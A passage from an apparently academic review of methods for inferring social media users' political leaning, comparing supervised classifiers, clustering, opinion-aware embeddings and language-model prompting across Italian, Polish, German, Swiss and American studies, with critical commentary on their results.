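Supervised methods also confuse similar parties. Baran and colleagues' Polish classifier, trained on labelled users' tweets, made most of its errors between parties with similar views. On single tweets, its F1 was 0.76 for Law and Justice, the largest party, but 0.21 for the Left and 0.12 for the centrist Poland 2050. The small parties had fewer training examples, which probably explains part of the difference.

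Fagni and Cresci point out that users often agree with several parties from the same side. The Polish study included 33 users who divided their likes more evenly between parties. For these users, combining predictions for several tweets gave an F1 only slightly above 0.5, compared with 0.85 for users who clearly preferred one party. A method that must name one party will score poorly on such users even when it has correctly detected that they like two.

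### Attacks, praise and road repairs

Many errors began with the classifier that scores individual tweets. Fagni and Cresci give several examples:

| Content of the tweet | Party | Score for that party |
|---|---|---|
| Calls Matteo Salvini "mythical" and "our captain" | League | 0.066 |
| Predicts that Italians will choose Salvini | League | 0.126 |
| Insults Silvio Berlusconi and tells him to retire | Forza Italia | 0.454 |
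| Insults a Brothers of Italy politician | Brothers of Italy | 0.470 |
| Reports that *Time* praised a castle near Rome | Five Star Movement | 0.480 |
| Announces the restoration of a fountain in Rome | Five Star Movement | 0.602 |
| Announces new asphalt on a street in Turin | Five Star Movement | 0.773 |

The insult to Berlusconi scored nearly seven times as high for his party as the praise for Salvini did for the League. Enrichment was supposed to teach the classifier that people name parties to attack them, but evidently did not do so reliably. Fagni and Cresci say the praise scored low because the training data contained too few tweets like it. Official accounts rarely address their own leader the way an admirer does.

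The tweets about the fountain and the asphalt may have scored high because both were retweets of Five Star Movement mayors, and the classifier had learned that the party's account promotes this kind of local work. Sharing such news is some evidence of approval, but a resident may just be glad about the road. Each user's vector has only five scores per party, so a few tweets about roadworks could outweigh clearer statements of support for another party.

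Fagni and Cresci recommend using a pretrained language model, which should help with the insults and the praise. It would help less with the retweets about local repairs, where the wording is clear but it is uncertain why someone shared them.

### Users who like one party and write for another

Fagni and Cresci also read the timelines of hand-picked users whom the method had placed far from their labelled party. Some of these users were in the region of an opposing pole. Most of them had liked many tweets from one party while supporting a different party in their own tweets.

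The method counts as wrong in these cases, but it may have been right about the person. Someone might like an opponent's tweets to save them, out of sarcasm, or because they have changed their mind. The person may also vote for the party whose tweets they like and have unusual reasons for writing as they do. Only asking them would settle it. Fagni and Cresci say that such large errors were few, but they do not report how many predictions of the wrong pole were due to a conflict between likes and tweets, so the scores cannot be adjusted for it.

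Some users in the middle of the map wrote too little about politics to be placed anywhere else, and some were automated accounts that posted news from every side. Others constantly attacked certain parties without ever supporting one. Knowing whom a user opposes helps to guess their leaning in a country with two political sides, but in Italy, someone who attacked the League might have supported any of several parties.

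### Whether supervised scores would fall over time

Fagni and Cresci argue that their test favoured supervised methods because they split users at random, which made the training and test users as similar as possible. In practice, political language changes over time, a problem known as concept drift. A supervised classifier keeps the boundaries it learned from old data, while a clustering method can draw new ones around current users.

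Supervised classifiers can go out of date. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to predict from a single tweet whether a politician was Republican or Democratic. A model trained on 2020 tweets had an F1 of 78.0 on other tweets from that year, but one trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4, about as well as guessing. On average, the score fell by 7.7 points for each year between the training and test data. Part of the drop may reflect a change in who was tweeting, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

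To test how well their method works over time, Fagni and Cresci held out 5,524 users whose collected tweets all came after 15 August 2019 and used everyone else for training and validation. Weighted F1 fell from 0.426 to 0.389 on parties but only from 0.772 to 0.771 on poles. Italy's government changed during this period, so the stable score on poles is a respectable result.

But the test covers less than two months, and the two groups of users differed in more than time. Anyone who posted more than about four times a day would have reached the limit of 200 tweets before reaching back to 15 August, so the later group probably contained many of the heaviest users. The earlier group could also include people who kept tweeting after that date. Fagni and Cresci also do not say that they trained the tweet classifier only on older posts from the party accounts. If they did not, the test does not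 show how well an outdated classifier works.

More importantly, they did not run a supervised method on the same split. Their argument holds only if supervised scores fall more than clustering scores, which they did not measure. At the rate in the American study, 7.7 points a year, accuracy would fall by about one point over seven weeks, far less than the best supervised classifier's 13-point lead on parties. This is only a rough guide, because the two tasks are very different and a change of government could make accuracy fall faster. Still, the clustering method itself lost almost four points on parties, so the experiment is not evidence that clustering withstands drift better.

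Clustering also leaves the classifier that scores tweets fixed, so it will go out of date unless someone retrains it on the parties' latest posts. Training a model on new text without labels may not be enough. Luu and colleagues trained their model on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before training it on labels from 2015, and this raised its score on 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8.

The supervised classifier in the Italian study could have fresh labels too. Fagni and Cresci produced its training labels by automatically collecting and clustering users' likes. A researcher who can still see who likes party tweets could repeat the process every few months and train a new classifier. The case for clustering is stronger where likes are unavailable, or where the users of interest differ from those who like party tweets, since supervised classifiers often perform poorly on groups they weren't trained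 on. In those cases, though, a researcher would also lack the labelled users that Fagni and Cresci used to choose their clustering settings.

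## Text embeddings that group users by topic instead of position

Embedding models have improved greatly since word2vec, whose averaged vectors gave almost useless clusters of Italian users. But developers still build general-purpose models to capture what a text is about, so two people arguing about guns from opposite sides tend to be closer together than two allies who write about different subjects. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but most tests used politicians or people voting on statements rather than ordinary users' free-form posts.

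### Why opponents end up close together

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, point out that developers train embedding models mainly for tasks such as search. A search for gun control should return relevant pages from both sides, so a good search model gives those pages similar embeddings.

In one of their examples, a statement argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. One rewrite keeps almost every word but says "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics, while another makes the original argument in new words. A standard model gave the original a similarity of 0.87 with the contradicting version and 0.82 with the agreeing one.

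Changing the subject of a text usually alters it far more than changing the opinion it expresses. In a toy example, two numbers describe each user. The first is 10 for users who write about guns and 0 for users who write about schools. The second is 1 for users on the left and −1 for users on the right.

| User | Vector | Average for the topic | Vector minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, guns | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
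| Right, guns | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Left, schools | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Right, schools | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

In the original vectors, the two opponents who write about guns are 2 apart, while the two left-wing users are 10 apart. The opponents are also closer by cosine similarity, at 0.98 compared with 0.10 for the left-wing users. K-means will therefore divide these users by topic, as in the earlier example of football and music. Subtracting each topic's average, as in the last column, leaves only position, so the two left-wing users end up at the same point.

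### What subtracting the topic removes

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, dealt with a similar problem. When they clustered US senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills, some clusters consisted mostly of tweets and others mostly of summaries, because the two kinds of text differ so much in style. To correct this they used an existing method called LEACE, which finds the matrix P that changes the vectors X as little as possible while satisfying

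Cov(PX, C) = 0

Here C records the source of each text. The condition requires the new vectors to have no covariance with the source, so every source has the same average vector. No linear classifier can then use the vectors to identify the source. If C recorded topics instead, subtracting each topic's average would satisfy the same condition.

In a test on newspaper articles, bills and executive orders, Fan and colleagues clustered texts by policy area, such as education. Removing information about the source from the embeddings raised cluster purity for all ten embedding models, from 0.33 to 0.48 for the best one. This supports the general idea of subtracting an unwanted attribute, but the experiment removed the source to reveal the topic and did not test whether removing the topic reveals political leaning.

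Fan and colleagues also warn that the procedure can distort anything that correlates with the attribute it removes. Topic and politics often correlate. Suppose three left-wing users at 1 and one right-wing user at −1 write about guns. Subtracting the topic's average position, 0.5, moves the left-wing users to 0.5 and the right-wing user to −1.5. If only left-wing users write about a topic, subtraction puts all of them at 0, and they look like moderates. The Turkish study of Erdoğan's supporters and opponents benefited from the two sides' tendency to discuss different things, and subtraction would have removed some of that information.

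A researcher also needs to know the topic of every post, and usually gets it by clustering the posts. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested how well LEACE works with k-means clusters in place of known labels, again using language or source as the unwanted attribute. On Swiss legal texts in three languages, the clusters matched the languages and worked as well as the true labels. They worked less well on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources, where a linear classifier could still identify the source with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.62 with the true labels.

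Kiepura and colleagues partly blame such failures on clusters that do not match the attribute. With political posts, a mismatch could do more harm than failing to remove all of the topic information. If gun owners and gun-control campaigners formed separate clusters, subtracting each cluster's average would remove the difference between the two sides.

The toy case also simplifies the problem by using one position axis for both topics. In a real embedding, the direction that separates left from right on guns may be unrelated to the one that separates them on schools. Suppose that after subtraction a left-wing user who writes about guns is at (1, 0), and that left-wing and right-wing users who write about schools are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The gun writer is then equally far from both, so the subtraction has not grouped the two left-wing users together.

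A user's stances on different policies can cancel out when averaged. An embedding may separate support for a policy from opposition to it, but the left supports some policies and opposes others. If support is 1 and opposition is −1, someone who supports gun control and opposes the death penalty has an average of 0, and so does someone with the opposite views.

### German politicians with the topics subtracted

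In a study first presented at a workshop in 2025, Wildemann and Elejalde applied topic subtraction to politicians (*Automated Identification of Competing Narratives in Political Discourse on Social Media*, 2026). They collected 189,850 tweets from 786 German politicians' accounts between January 2022 and June 2023, leaving out retweets, replies and quotes. They represented each tweet as a vector and clustered the tweets into 57 topics, which left 43 per cent of the tweets without a topic.

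The position of user u is

p(u) = average over topics t of [m(u, t) − c(t)]

where m(u, t) is the average vector of the user's tweets on topic t and c(t) is the average of all tweets on that topic. Every topic counts equally, so a politician who tweets mainly about energy does not end up in an energy cluster for that reason alone. But a single tweet on one topic counts as much as fifty on another. The topics also include small talk. The second largest has "good", "morning" and "day" among its keywords, and another covers football.

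Wildemann and Elejalde grouped the users with HDBSCAN and obtained six communities. They used the politicians' parties only to check the result, for 758 members of the main parties in parliament. On a two-dimensional map, the Greens and the far-right AfD were clearly apart. The centre-right CDU/CSU and centre-left SPD were in the middle, with their members spread out, and some members of the liberal FDP were close to the Greens.

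The method therefore separated the two parties that Wildemann and Elejalde chose as an example of clear opposition, but did not cleanly separate the larger ones. They did not expect it to, because the larger parties contain a range of views. They give no purity or F1, so the result cannot be compared with those from Italy or Turkey. Tone may account for part of the separation, because the Greens were in government at the time, the AfD was in opposition, and opposition politicians complain more. But the SPD led that government and did not end up beside the Greens, so tone is unlikely to explain the whole map.

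The only political information used in the fitting was the decision to study politicians, and the researchers did not try the method on anyone else. It would probably work less well on ordinary users. Politicians write about many of the same subjects, so two members of a party can have similar averages even if the left-right direction differs from topic to topic. That overlap is missing when two voters each write about only one subject and the subjects differ. Most voters would also have far less text to average than the politicians, who each had about 137 tweets assigned to a topic, or between two and three for each of the 57 topics.

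Subtraction also doesn't remove differences within a topic. Wildemann and Elejalde found 12 storylines within the energy topic alone, so a user who tweets about gas prices and one who tweets about renewable energy may still be far apart, regardless of their views on either.

### Retraining an embedding to follow opinions

Blair and colleagues changed the embedding itself. They worked with 11 datasets from projects in which people write down their opinions and then vote on or rate other statements. If a person with text a preferred statement p to statement n, the embedding should put p closer to a. For vectors of length 1, the difference in cosine similarity splits into two parts:

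cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ(opinion) + Δ(everything else)

"Everything else" includes wording and style. Ordinary cosine similarity weights the two parts equally. People who agree often use similar words, so the two parts usually give similar results, and a model that mostly detects vocabulary can appear to detect opinions.

To separate the effect of opinion from that of wording, Blair and colleagues made 875 "hard" examples by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred or agreeing statement was closer. Random guessing would score 50%.

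| Model | Real votes and ratings | Hard examples | Real, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| E5-large | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| MPNet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

Before retraining, BGE-large put the opposing statement closer in about 94 per cent of the hard examples. This is strong evidence that the way these models measure similarity of meaning does not capture similarity of opinion.

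The retraining used more examples of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a range of opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, GPT-4o rewrote them, and each embedding model learned to place the agreeing version closer to the original. For Sentence-T5-XL, 750 examples were enough. The procedure uses no party labels or votes. Its political information comes from the choice of issues and from the language models' ability to tell which statements agree.

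The gains on real votes and ratings were much smaller, at 3.4 percentage points for the best model. Retraining made that model more accurate for 52 per cent of the 442 participants in the test and less accurate for 31 per cent. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 913 of the remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61 per cent to surface similarity and another fifth to people having written too little to reveal their preference, so retraining had only partly solved the original problem.

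In a small clustering experiment, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each participant's comments in three online discussions, grouped the participants with k-means, and checked how often people agreed with comments from their own group. With the original embedding, agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher for comments from a person's own group than for those from other groups. Retraining raised the difference to 6.7 points. This test is more relevant here than one on politicians because the participants were ordinary people writing freely, but the clusters improved only slightly and were not compared with parties.

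Each training example also dealt with a single issue, since both rewritten versions came from the same text. The model could learn from these examples that two arguments for legal abortion belong together, but not that people who support legal abortion often support gun control too. Inferring someone's party from posts on different subjects requires knowing which positions tend to go together across issues.

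Blair and colleagues got better results from participants' actual votes and ratings, which they used to learn which 20 directions in the unchanged embedding mattered for each dataset. This raised accuracy on real preferences to 77.6 per cent, and about 50 labelled comparisons per dataset were enough to match the retrained model. A simple linear map was sufficient, so the original embedding must already have contained information about opinions, much as word2vec's averages contained political information that k-means did not recover. But the directions have to be learned again for each subject, and users of most social media do not vote on one another's statements. In the clustering experiment, this version did about as well as the retrained model on average, but its results varied much more.

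### Learning which opinions go together

*PRISM* (2025) finds controversial topics automatically and scores a text's political bias on each, using a model trained on weak labels. Because each topic has its own dimension, a position on guns cannot cancel out one on the death penalty. But two users with the same leaning who write about different topics still have no informative dimension in common unless something links the topics.

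In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) learned those links from votes on Debate.org, a site where users debated propositions such as "Abortion is morally justified" and voted for or against them. The data covered 40,280 users and 59,986 propositions. The researchers turned each vote into a sentence beginning "I agree with the following" or "I disagree with the following", converted that sentence into a vector, and represented each user by the average of their vectors.

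The original embedding model split the sentences into an "agree" group and a "disagree" group. This is the cancelling problem in practice, because liberals and conservatives each agree with some propositions and disagree with others. Averages of these vectors mostly reflect how often a person votes yes.

Lee and colleagues retrained the model on groups of three sentences. The first was a starting opinion, the second one that the same users often held, and the third either its direct opposite or an opinion popular among people who held that opposite. The training reduced

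L = max(d(first, second) − d(first, third) + 5, 0)

where d is distance. If the second sentence is 10 away and the third is 12 away, the loss is 3. It falls to zero once the third is at least 5 further away than the second. Support for legal abortion and support for same-sex marriage thus move closer together because the same people voted for both, however little the sentences have in common.

On propositions kept out of training, the share of correctly ordered groups rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The original 38 per cent was worse than chance, probably because a direct opposite repeats the whole proposition and changes only "agree" to "disagree".

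Among users who had stated a party in their profiles, Democrats and Republicans overlapped heavily in plots based on the original model and were much further apart after retraining. Lee and colleagues had not used party in the training, so this is good evidence that a model can learn from people's votes which opinions on different issues go together. But they show the separation only in plots and do not report how many users a clustering algorithm would group with their own party. Most of the votes that determined users' positions in the plots had also been in the training data, so the parties may be less separated for new users.

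Predicting a user's vote on a new proposition was much harder. The retrained model chose the side closer to the user's average and was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the original model and 53 per cent for always choosing the more popular side. It was more accurate for users with more past votes, and more accurate on religion than on sport or games.

These were ordinary users, and many had stated their party, which is rare in this field. But their positions came from votes on clear propositions rather than from anything they had written, and tweets rarely express agreement or disagreement so explicitly. To use this method on social media, a researcher would first have to work out what each post supports or opposes, which is the hard part. Lee and colleagues leave that to future work.

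### A partisan axis between matched clusters

Another remedy is to keep a general-purpose embedding and look for one political direction in it. Ameen and Healey took the idea from a 2021 study of Reddit by Waller and Anderson, who represented each community as a vector based on which users commented there, ignoring the text. Waller and Anderson started with r/democrats and r/Conservative, which differed mainly in politics, and used an algorithm to find nine similar pairs. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get a partisan axis on which they could place every other community.

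In the toy case, subtracting the embedding of the left-wing user who writes about guns from that of the right-wing user who does gives (10, −1) − (10, 1) = (0, −2), which is purely political. If the two users write about different subjects, the difference is (0, −1) − (10, 1) = (−10, −2), which is mostly about topic. The method therefore depends on matching the subjects within each pair.

Ameen and Healey replaced communities with clusters of posts. They gave each of their 36 clusters, about 1.3 million Bluesky and Truth Social posts in all, the average AllSides rating of the outlets its posts linked to, from −2 for the far left to 2 for the far right. An average based on a handful of links is unreliable, so they moved it towards the overall average:

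rating = B × (cluster average) + (1 − B) × (overall average), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of posts with rated links, σ² is the variance of their ratings within the cluster, and τ² is the variance of ratings in the whole dataset. If both variances are 1, B is 0.5 for a cluster with one such post and 0.99 for a cluster with 99. Ameen and Healey called a cluster left-leaning at −0.5 or below and right-leaning at 0.5 or above. They then chose the four left-right pairs with the most similar centres.

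| Left-leaning cluster | Right-leaning cluster | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats criticising their own party's strategy | Hostility to Democrats | 0.70 |
| Support for Palestinians, criticism of Biden over Israel | Anger about immigration and the border | 0.56 |
| Criticism of Trump's MAGA movement | Conservative outrage and patriotism | 0.48 |
| Trump's controversies | Conspiracy theories and extremism | 0.14 |

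The first pair is a reasonable match. The second compares posts about Israel with posts about immigration, and the fourth pair has little in common. Averaging the four differences should cancel some of the unrelated subject matter, but with so few pairs, much of it probably remains. A post's score is its vector multiplied by this average difference, then rescaled.

Ameen and Healey checked the axis on posts that contained rated links and came from outside the eight clusters. The correlation between a post's score and the rating of the outlet it linked to was 0.365. However, Bluesky's links averaged −1.34 and Truth Social's averaged 1.25, with little overlap. The published figures imply that a post's platform alone would correlate with the outlet's rating at about 0.8. The axis could therefore reach 0.365 by picking up some of the platforms' differences in style, without distinguishing left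 from right within either platform. Fan and colleagues found that such differences easily dominate an embedding, and removing them here would also remove much of the political difference.

The test on 848,081 posts from X is more convincing because all the posts came from one platform, which was not used to build the axis. The correlation was 0.193, so the scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in outlet ratings. This is a weak result, but the ratings are themselves a poor guide because people also link to articles they dislike. Choosing matched pairs did help, since of the 630 axes that Ameen and Healey could make from any two clusters, none did better on Bluesky and Truth Social, and only about three did better on X.

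The axis is also unreliable for criticism from a politician's own side, as Burnham's method was with Ocasio-Cortez. On Bluesky, posts that mentioned Biden scored right-leaning on average in September 2024, after he had left the race. Ameen and Healey take this as a sign that the left's support for him had faded, but criticising Biden does not make a left-wing user right-leaning.

The political information in this method comes from ratings of 104 news sites, so the method can be used only where somebody has rated the press. Truth Social's most cited "news source" was Rumble, a video site that hosts many channels and received almost a third of the platform's links. The posts came from more than 200,000 ordinary users, but Ameen and Healey scored only the posts. They did not average the scores for each user or compare them with anyone's party.

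### Bluesky clusters that were meant to be topics

Text embeddings tend to group texts by subject, which helps researchers who want to know what people are discussing. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* applied embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN to about 1.3 million individual posts and found 81 topic clusters, including the war in Ukraine, trade tensions between the United States and Canada, and trends in game development. Rashed and colleagues had used the same sequence of methods to find supporters and opponents of Erdoğan, and had largely avoided topic clusters by keeping only tweets about one target.

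After looking at the clusters, the Bluesky researchers chose ten broad political topics and had a language model assign each political post to one of them. They did not treat the clusters as political camps. They also did not rely on the clusters to collect all the posts about a subject, because groups that use different vocabularies may discuss the same issue in posts that do not appear similar.

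In a separate step, a language model read up to ten posts that each user had written or reposted on a topic and classified the user's stance. The researchers checked samples of the results but did not validate them on a large scale. The model classified 82 per cent of users as opposed to the Trump administration, 17 per cent as neutral and 1 per cent as supportive.

With numbers like these, no clustering method is likely to find two opposing sides. The researchers also grouped users by their reposts and found three groups on the topic of the Trump administration. At least 78 per cent of users in each group opposed Trump.

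## Language models asked directly for a user's party

Embedding methods need extra steps to infer similar politics from similar wording. A more direct method is to show a large language model what someone has written and ask which party the person supports. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this on about 5,500 users of Debate.org and Reddit in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Several of the researchers had previously built the belief space from Debate.org votes, but this time they used what people wrote.

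### The users and the prompt

The first group was 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party on the site, 1,776 of them Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. They wrote 22,265 texts, counting everything one person wrote in a debate as one text. Each debate had one of 23 subject headings, such as politics, religion or music.

Reddit users do not state a party, so Lee and colleagues took labels from two partisan subreddits (communities devoted to one subject), r/Conservative and r/democrats. They reasoned that members upvote their own side, so they dropped commenters whose comments there had a negative average score (upvotes minus downvotes). They picked 1,000 of the remaining users from each subreddit and collected up to 100 of each user's recent comments from elsewhere on Reddit. They combined each user's comments in the same subreddit into one text, which gave 45,960 texts by 1,992 users.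 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted the subreddits under the same 23 headings.

To check these labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two communities and guessed each commenter's party. Their majority vote matched the label 92 per cent of the time. This means that comments r/Conservative approves of sound Republican to readers, but nobody asked the commenters how they vote.

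The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, to choose whether a user's position fits the Republican or the Democratic Party better, with no "neither" option, and to rate confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. Each model classified one text at a time, with no information about other users. Llama often answered in the wrong format, so its prompt included two examples, one supporting universal healthcare and one supporting lower business taxes.

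### Combining a user's texts

On single texts, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where random guessing would score 0.5. Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. Low scores are unsurprising because the models had to name a party for every text, even advice about a truck or a television series. GPT-4o's F1 ranged from around 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident to above 0.8 on those where it was most confident.

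Lee and colleagues combined the answers for each user in three ways:

- **Majority vote** chooses the party named for the most texts.
- **The confidence-weighted average** counts Republican as 1 and Democratic as 0, weights each answer by its confidence, and rounds the result.
- **The maximum-confidence method** keeps only the texts with the user's highest confidence score and takes a majority vote among those.

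Suppose the model labels three of a user's texts Republican, with confidences of 1, 1 and 2, and a fourth Democratic, with a confidence of 5. The majority vote is Republican. The weighted average is 4/9, or 0.44, which rounds to Democratic, and the maximum-confidence method also gives Democratic. If the model labels a fifth text Republican with a confidence of 2, the weighted average rises to 6/11, or 0.55, which rounds to Republican, while the maximum-confidence method still gives Democratic.

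The maximum-confidence method usually worked best. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, and the per-user scores use this method. "General" texts are those under any heading except politics.

| Site | Single texts | Per user, political texts | Per user, general texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.685 |
| Reddit | 0.624 | 0.829 | 0.799 |

On Reddit, the method used an average of only 2.4 of each user's 21 general texts. Fagni and Cresci kept only the five highest scores for each party for a similar reason.

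Many of the general texts behind the high Reddit score were probably political. The subreddits under general headings include r/FOXNEWS, r/climateskeptics and r/MarchAgainstNazis, and the researchers chose the users in September 2024, two months before a presidential election. In a stricter test on half the users, Lee and colleagues used a trained classifier to remove general texts that looked political. GPT-4o then scored 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. The Reddit score may still be too high, because the classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.673 there and must have missed many political texts.

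The 0.829 for political texts is also slightly doubtful. The researchers say they removed comments from the two communities that supplied the labels, yet r/Conservative is first on their list of the most common political subreddits in the data.

### Trained classifiers on the same texts

Lee and colleagues also trained several conventional classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines, on word frequencies or text embeddings. The table compares GPT-4o with the best of these classifiers in each column. All per-user scores use majority vote.

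| Texts | Best trained classifier, single texts | GPT-4o, single texts | Best trained classifier, per user | GPT-4o, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, political | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.592 | 0.727 |
| Debate.org, general | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.599 | 0.632 |
| Reddit, political | 0.659 | 0.776 | 0.661 | 0.776 |
| Reddit, general | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.619 | 0.642 |

GPT-4o scores highest in every comparison, by about 0.1 on political texts but by no more than about 0.03 on general ones. With the maximum-confidence method, its user-level scores on general texts rise to 0.649 and 0.689. The researchers did not apply this method to the trained classifiers because, they said, those classifiers produce no confidence scores. But logistic regression, one of these classifiers, gives a probability with every prediction, which they could have used instead.

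GPT-4o's scores per user are lower here than in the main results, probably because the researchers divided the data into fifths and tested on one at a time. If they divided texts rather than users, each test would contain only about a fifth of a person's writing, which would explain the lower scores. The trained classifiers would also have seen other texts by the same people, an advantage GPT-4o did not have. When the researchers limited each Debate.org user to ten texts, the best trained classifier's F1 on single texts fell from 0.615 to 0.572, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.647 to 0.659. The classifier's fall may be partly due to having less training data.

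The comparison leaves out the strongest supervised methods, since none of the trained classifiers was a fine-tuned language model. In Niu and colleagues' study, such a model did far better than retweet clustering on the hand-labelled users. GPT-4o beat older supervised methods without any labelled users, but a modern classifier trained on the same labels might have beaten GPT-4o. Llama's results were weaker, and on Reddit it did worse than the best trained classifier both on single texts and per user under majority vote.

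### Subjects and words that reveal a party

On Debate.org, texts about religion (F1 of 0.742) revealed a user's party almost as well as texts about politics. Among the examples Lee and colleagues give, science (0.698) and health (0.687) came next, while sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. GPT-4o and Llama did best on broadly the same subjects. GPT-4o's best subjects were also broadly the same on both sites, with a correlation of 0.67 between its scores by subject.

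Two measures predicted how revealing a subject would be: how close its debates were to political ones in an embedding space, and how many of its participants also debated politics. People who argue about politics may carry its vocabulary into other discussions. Because the two measures overlap, it is hard to say which matters more.

To look for revealing words, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts containing each word. In debates about health, "abortion" scored high and "foods" low. In Reddit discussions of cars, "Tesla" scored high and "car" low, and among music fans, "Taylor Swift" scored near the top.

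Some of these words came mostly from one party. Democrats, for example, were much more likely to mention Taylor Swift or Rivian, an electric vehicle maker. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting those terms would reveal little about a user's party. GPT-4o was still more accurate on texts containing such words, so it was probably using what people said about the subject. The topic model could not do this, so it treated Jeff Sessions's attacks on DACA as a sign of moderation.

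The analysis does not prove that any particular word changed an answer. A comment about Taylor Swift may also mention an endorsement or an insult that reveals much more about the user's party. Deleting her name and asking the model again would show how much the name mattered, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

### Political knowledge from pretraining

This method needs no labelled users. Unlike clustering, it classifies each user separately, so the result for one user doesn't depend on how many others are in the data. The researcher names the parties in the prompt and so doesn't have to map users or name clusters.

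The model's political knowledge comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing. That writing includes news reports, party programmes and many posts by people who mention their politics alongside their religion, jobs and tastes, so the model can learn which views and habits go with which party. The training text therefore still contains political labels, but nobody had to collect them for this task.

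This makes the method easy to use but hard to inspect. Anyone can read the tweets that trained Fagni and Cresci's classifier, but OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o was trained on. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the model's answer comes from the user's text and how much from biases it absorbed in training. The Debate.org texts are also old and public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them before. The Reddit comments are less likely to have this problem because the researchers collected recent ones about a month after the date of the model version they used.

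The prompt limits the method to two parties, just as Fagni and Cresci's list limits theirs to eight. The model has to assign one of the two even to a socialist who despises both.

### Survey participants and chatbot users

The users in this test were split almost evenly between supporters of two parties, and all had signalled their party by naming it or by posting in a partisan community. As with earlier classifiers, such users are probably easier to identify than the majority, who say little about politics.

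In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) used a more ordinary sample of 1,384 X users, mostly from Britain, the United States, Canada and southern Europe. These users had taken part in a 2018 survey and described their own politics on a five-point scale. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, only the account names and let the models look them up on the web.

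Political orientation was harder to infer than age, gender or social class. With three possible answers, GPT-4o was right more than half the time and o3 less than half. Random guessing is too easy a baseline, though Alizadeh and colleagues use it when they describe accuracy above 50 per cent as substantially better than chance. They had merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into one group, which may well have contained most of the participants. If so, a model that always answered "moderate" would also have been right more than half the time.

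It is also uncertain how much the models relied on people's posts. In a separate test with 48 artificial accounts, X suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and picture visible. The models still answered, and their accuracy on politics did not differ significantly.

Chatbot conversations contain more text than social media posts, though people write them for a different purpose. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then inferred each student's political views from the conversations. Of the students, 71 per cent rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their views at least somewhat accurate, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. The sample is tiny and "somewhat accurate" is a lenient standard, but the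 students knew their own views, which makes them better judges than strangers reading a few posts.

Models do much better when someone states a political opinion outright, though many ordinary users never do. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98 per cent accuracy on one set and 84.5 per cent on another.

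Newer models may infer more from the same text, and researchers already rely on them to label users. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and a small Qwen model to classify the political leaning of the people who posted 3,340 questions to r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. They kept the 2,552 questions on which both models agreed. This removes some doubtful cases, but two models that learned the same stereotypes can both give the same wrong answer. Tang and colleagues were selecting questions for another experiment and did not measure accuracy against people's known politics.

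### Swiss and German politicians

In a country with many parties, a model has to do more than tell left from right. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) asked several models to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), and compared the answers with positions estimated from 1,000 votes.

The basic prompt gave the politician's name, party and party bloc, but nothing the politician had said or written. GPT-5 may therefore have used what it learned about the politician in training, as well as the party label. The table shows how far each method was, on average, from the vote-based position.

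| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Giving everyone the overall average | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5, given three politicians' scores as examples | 0.61 |
| Giving everyone their party's average | 0.30 |

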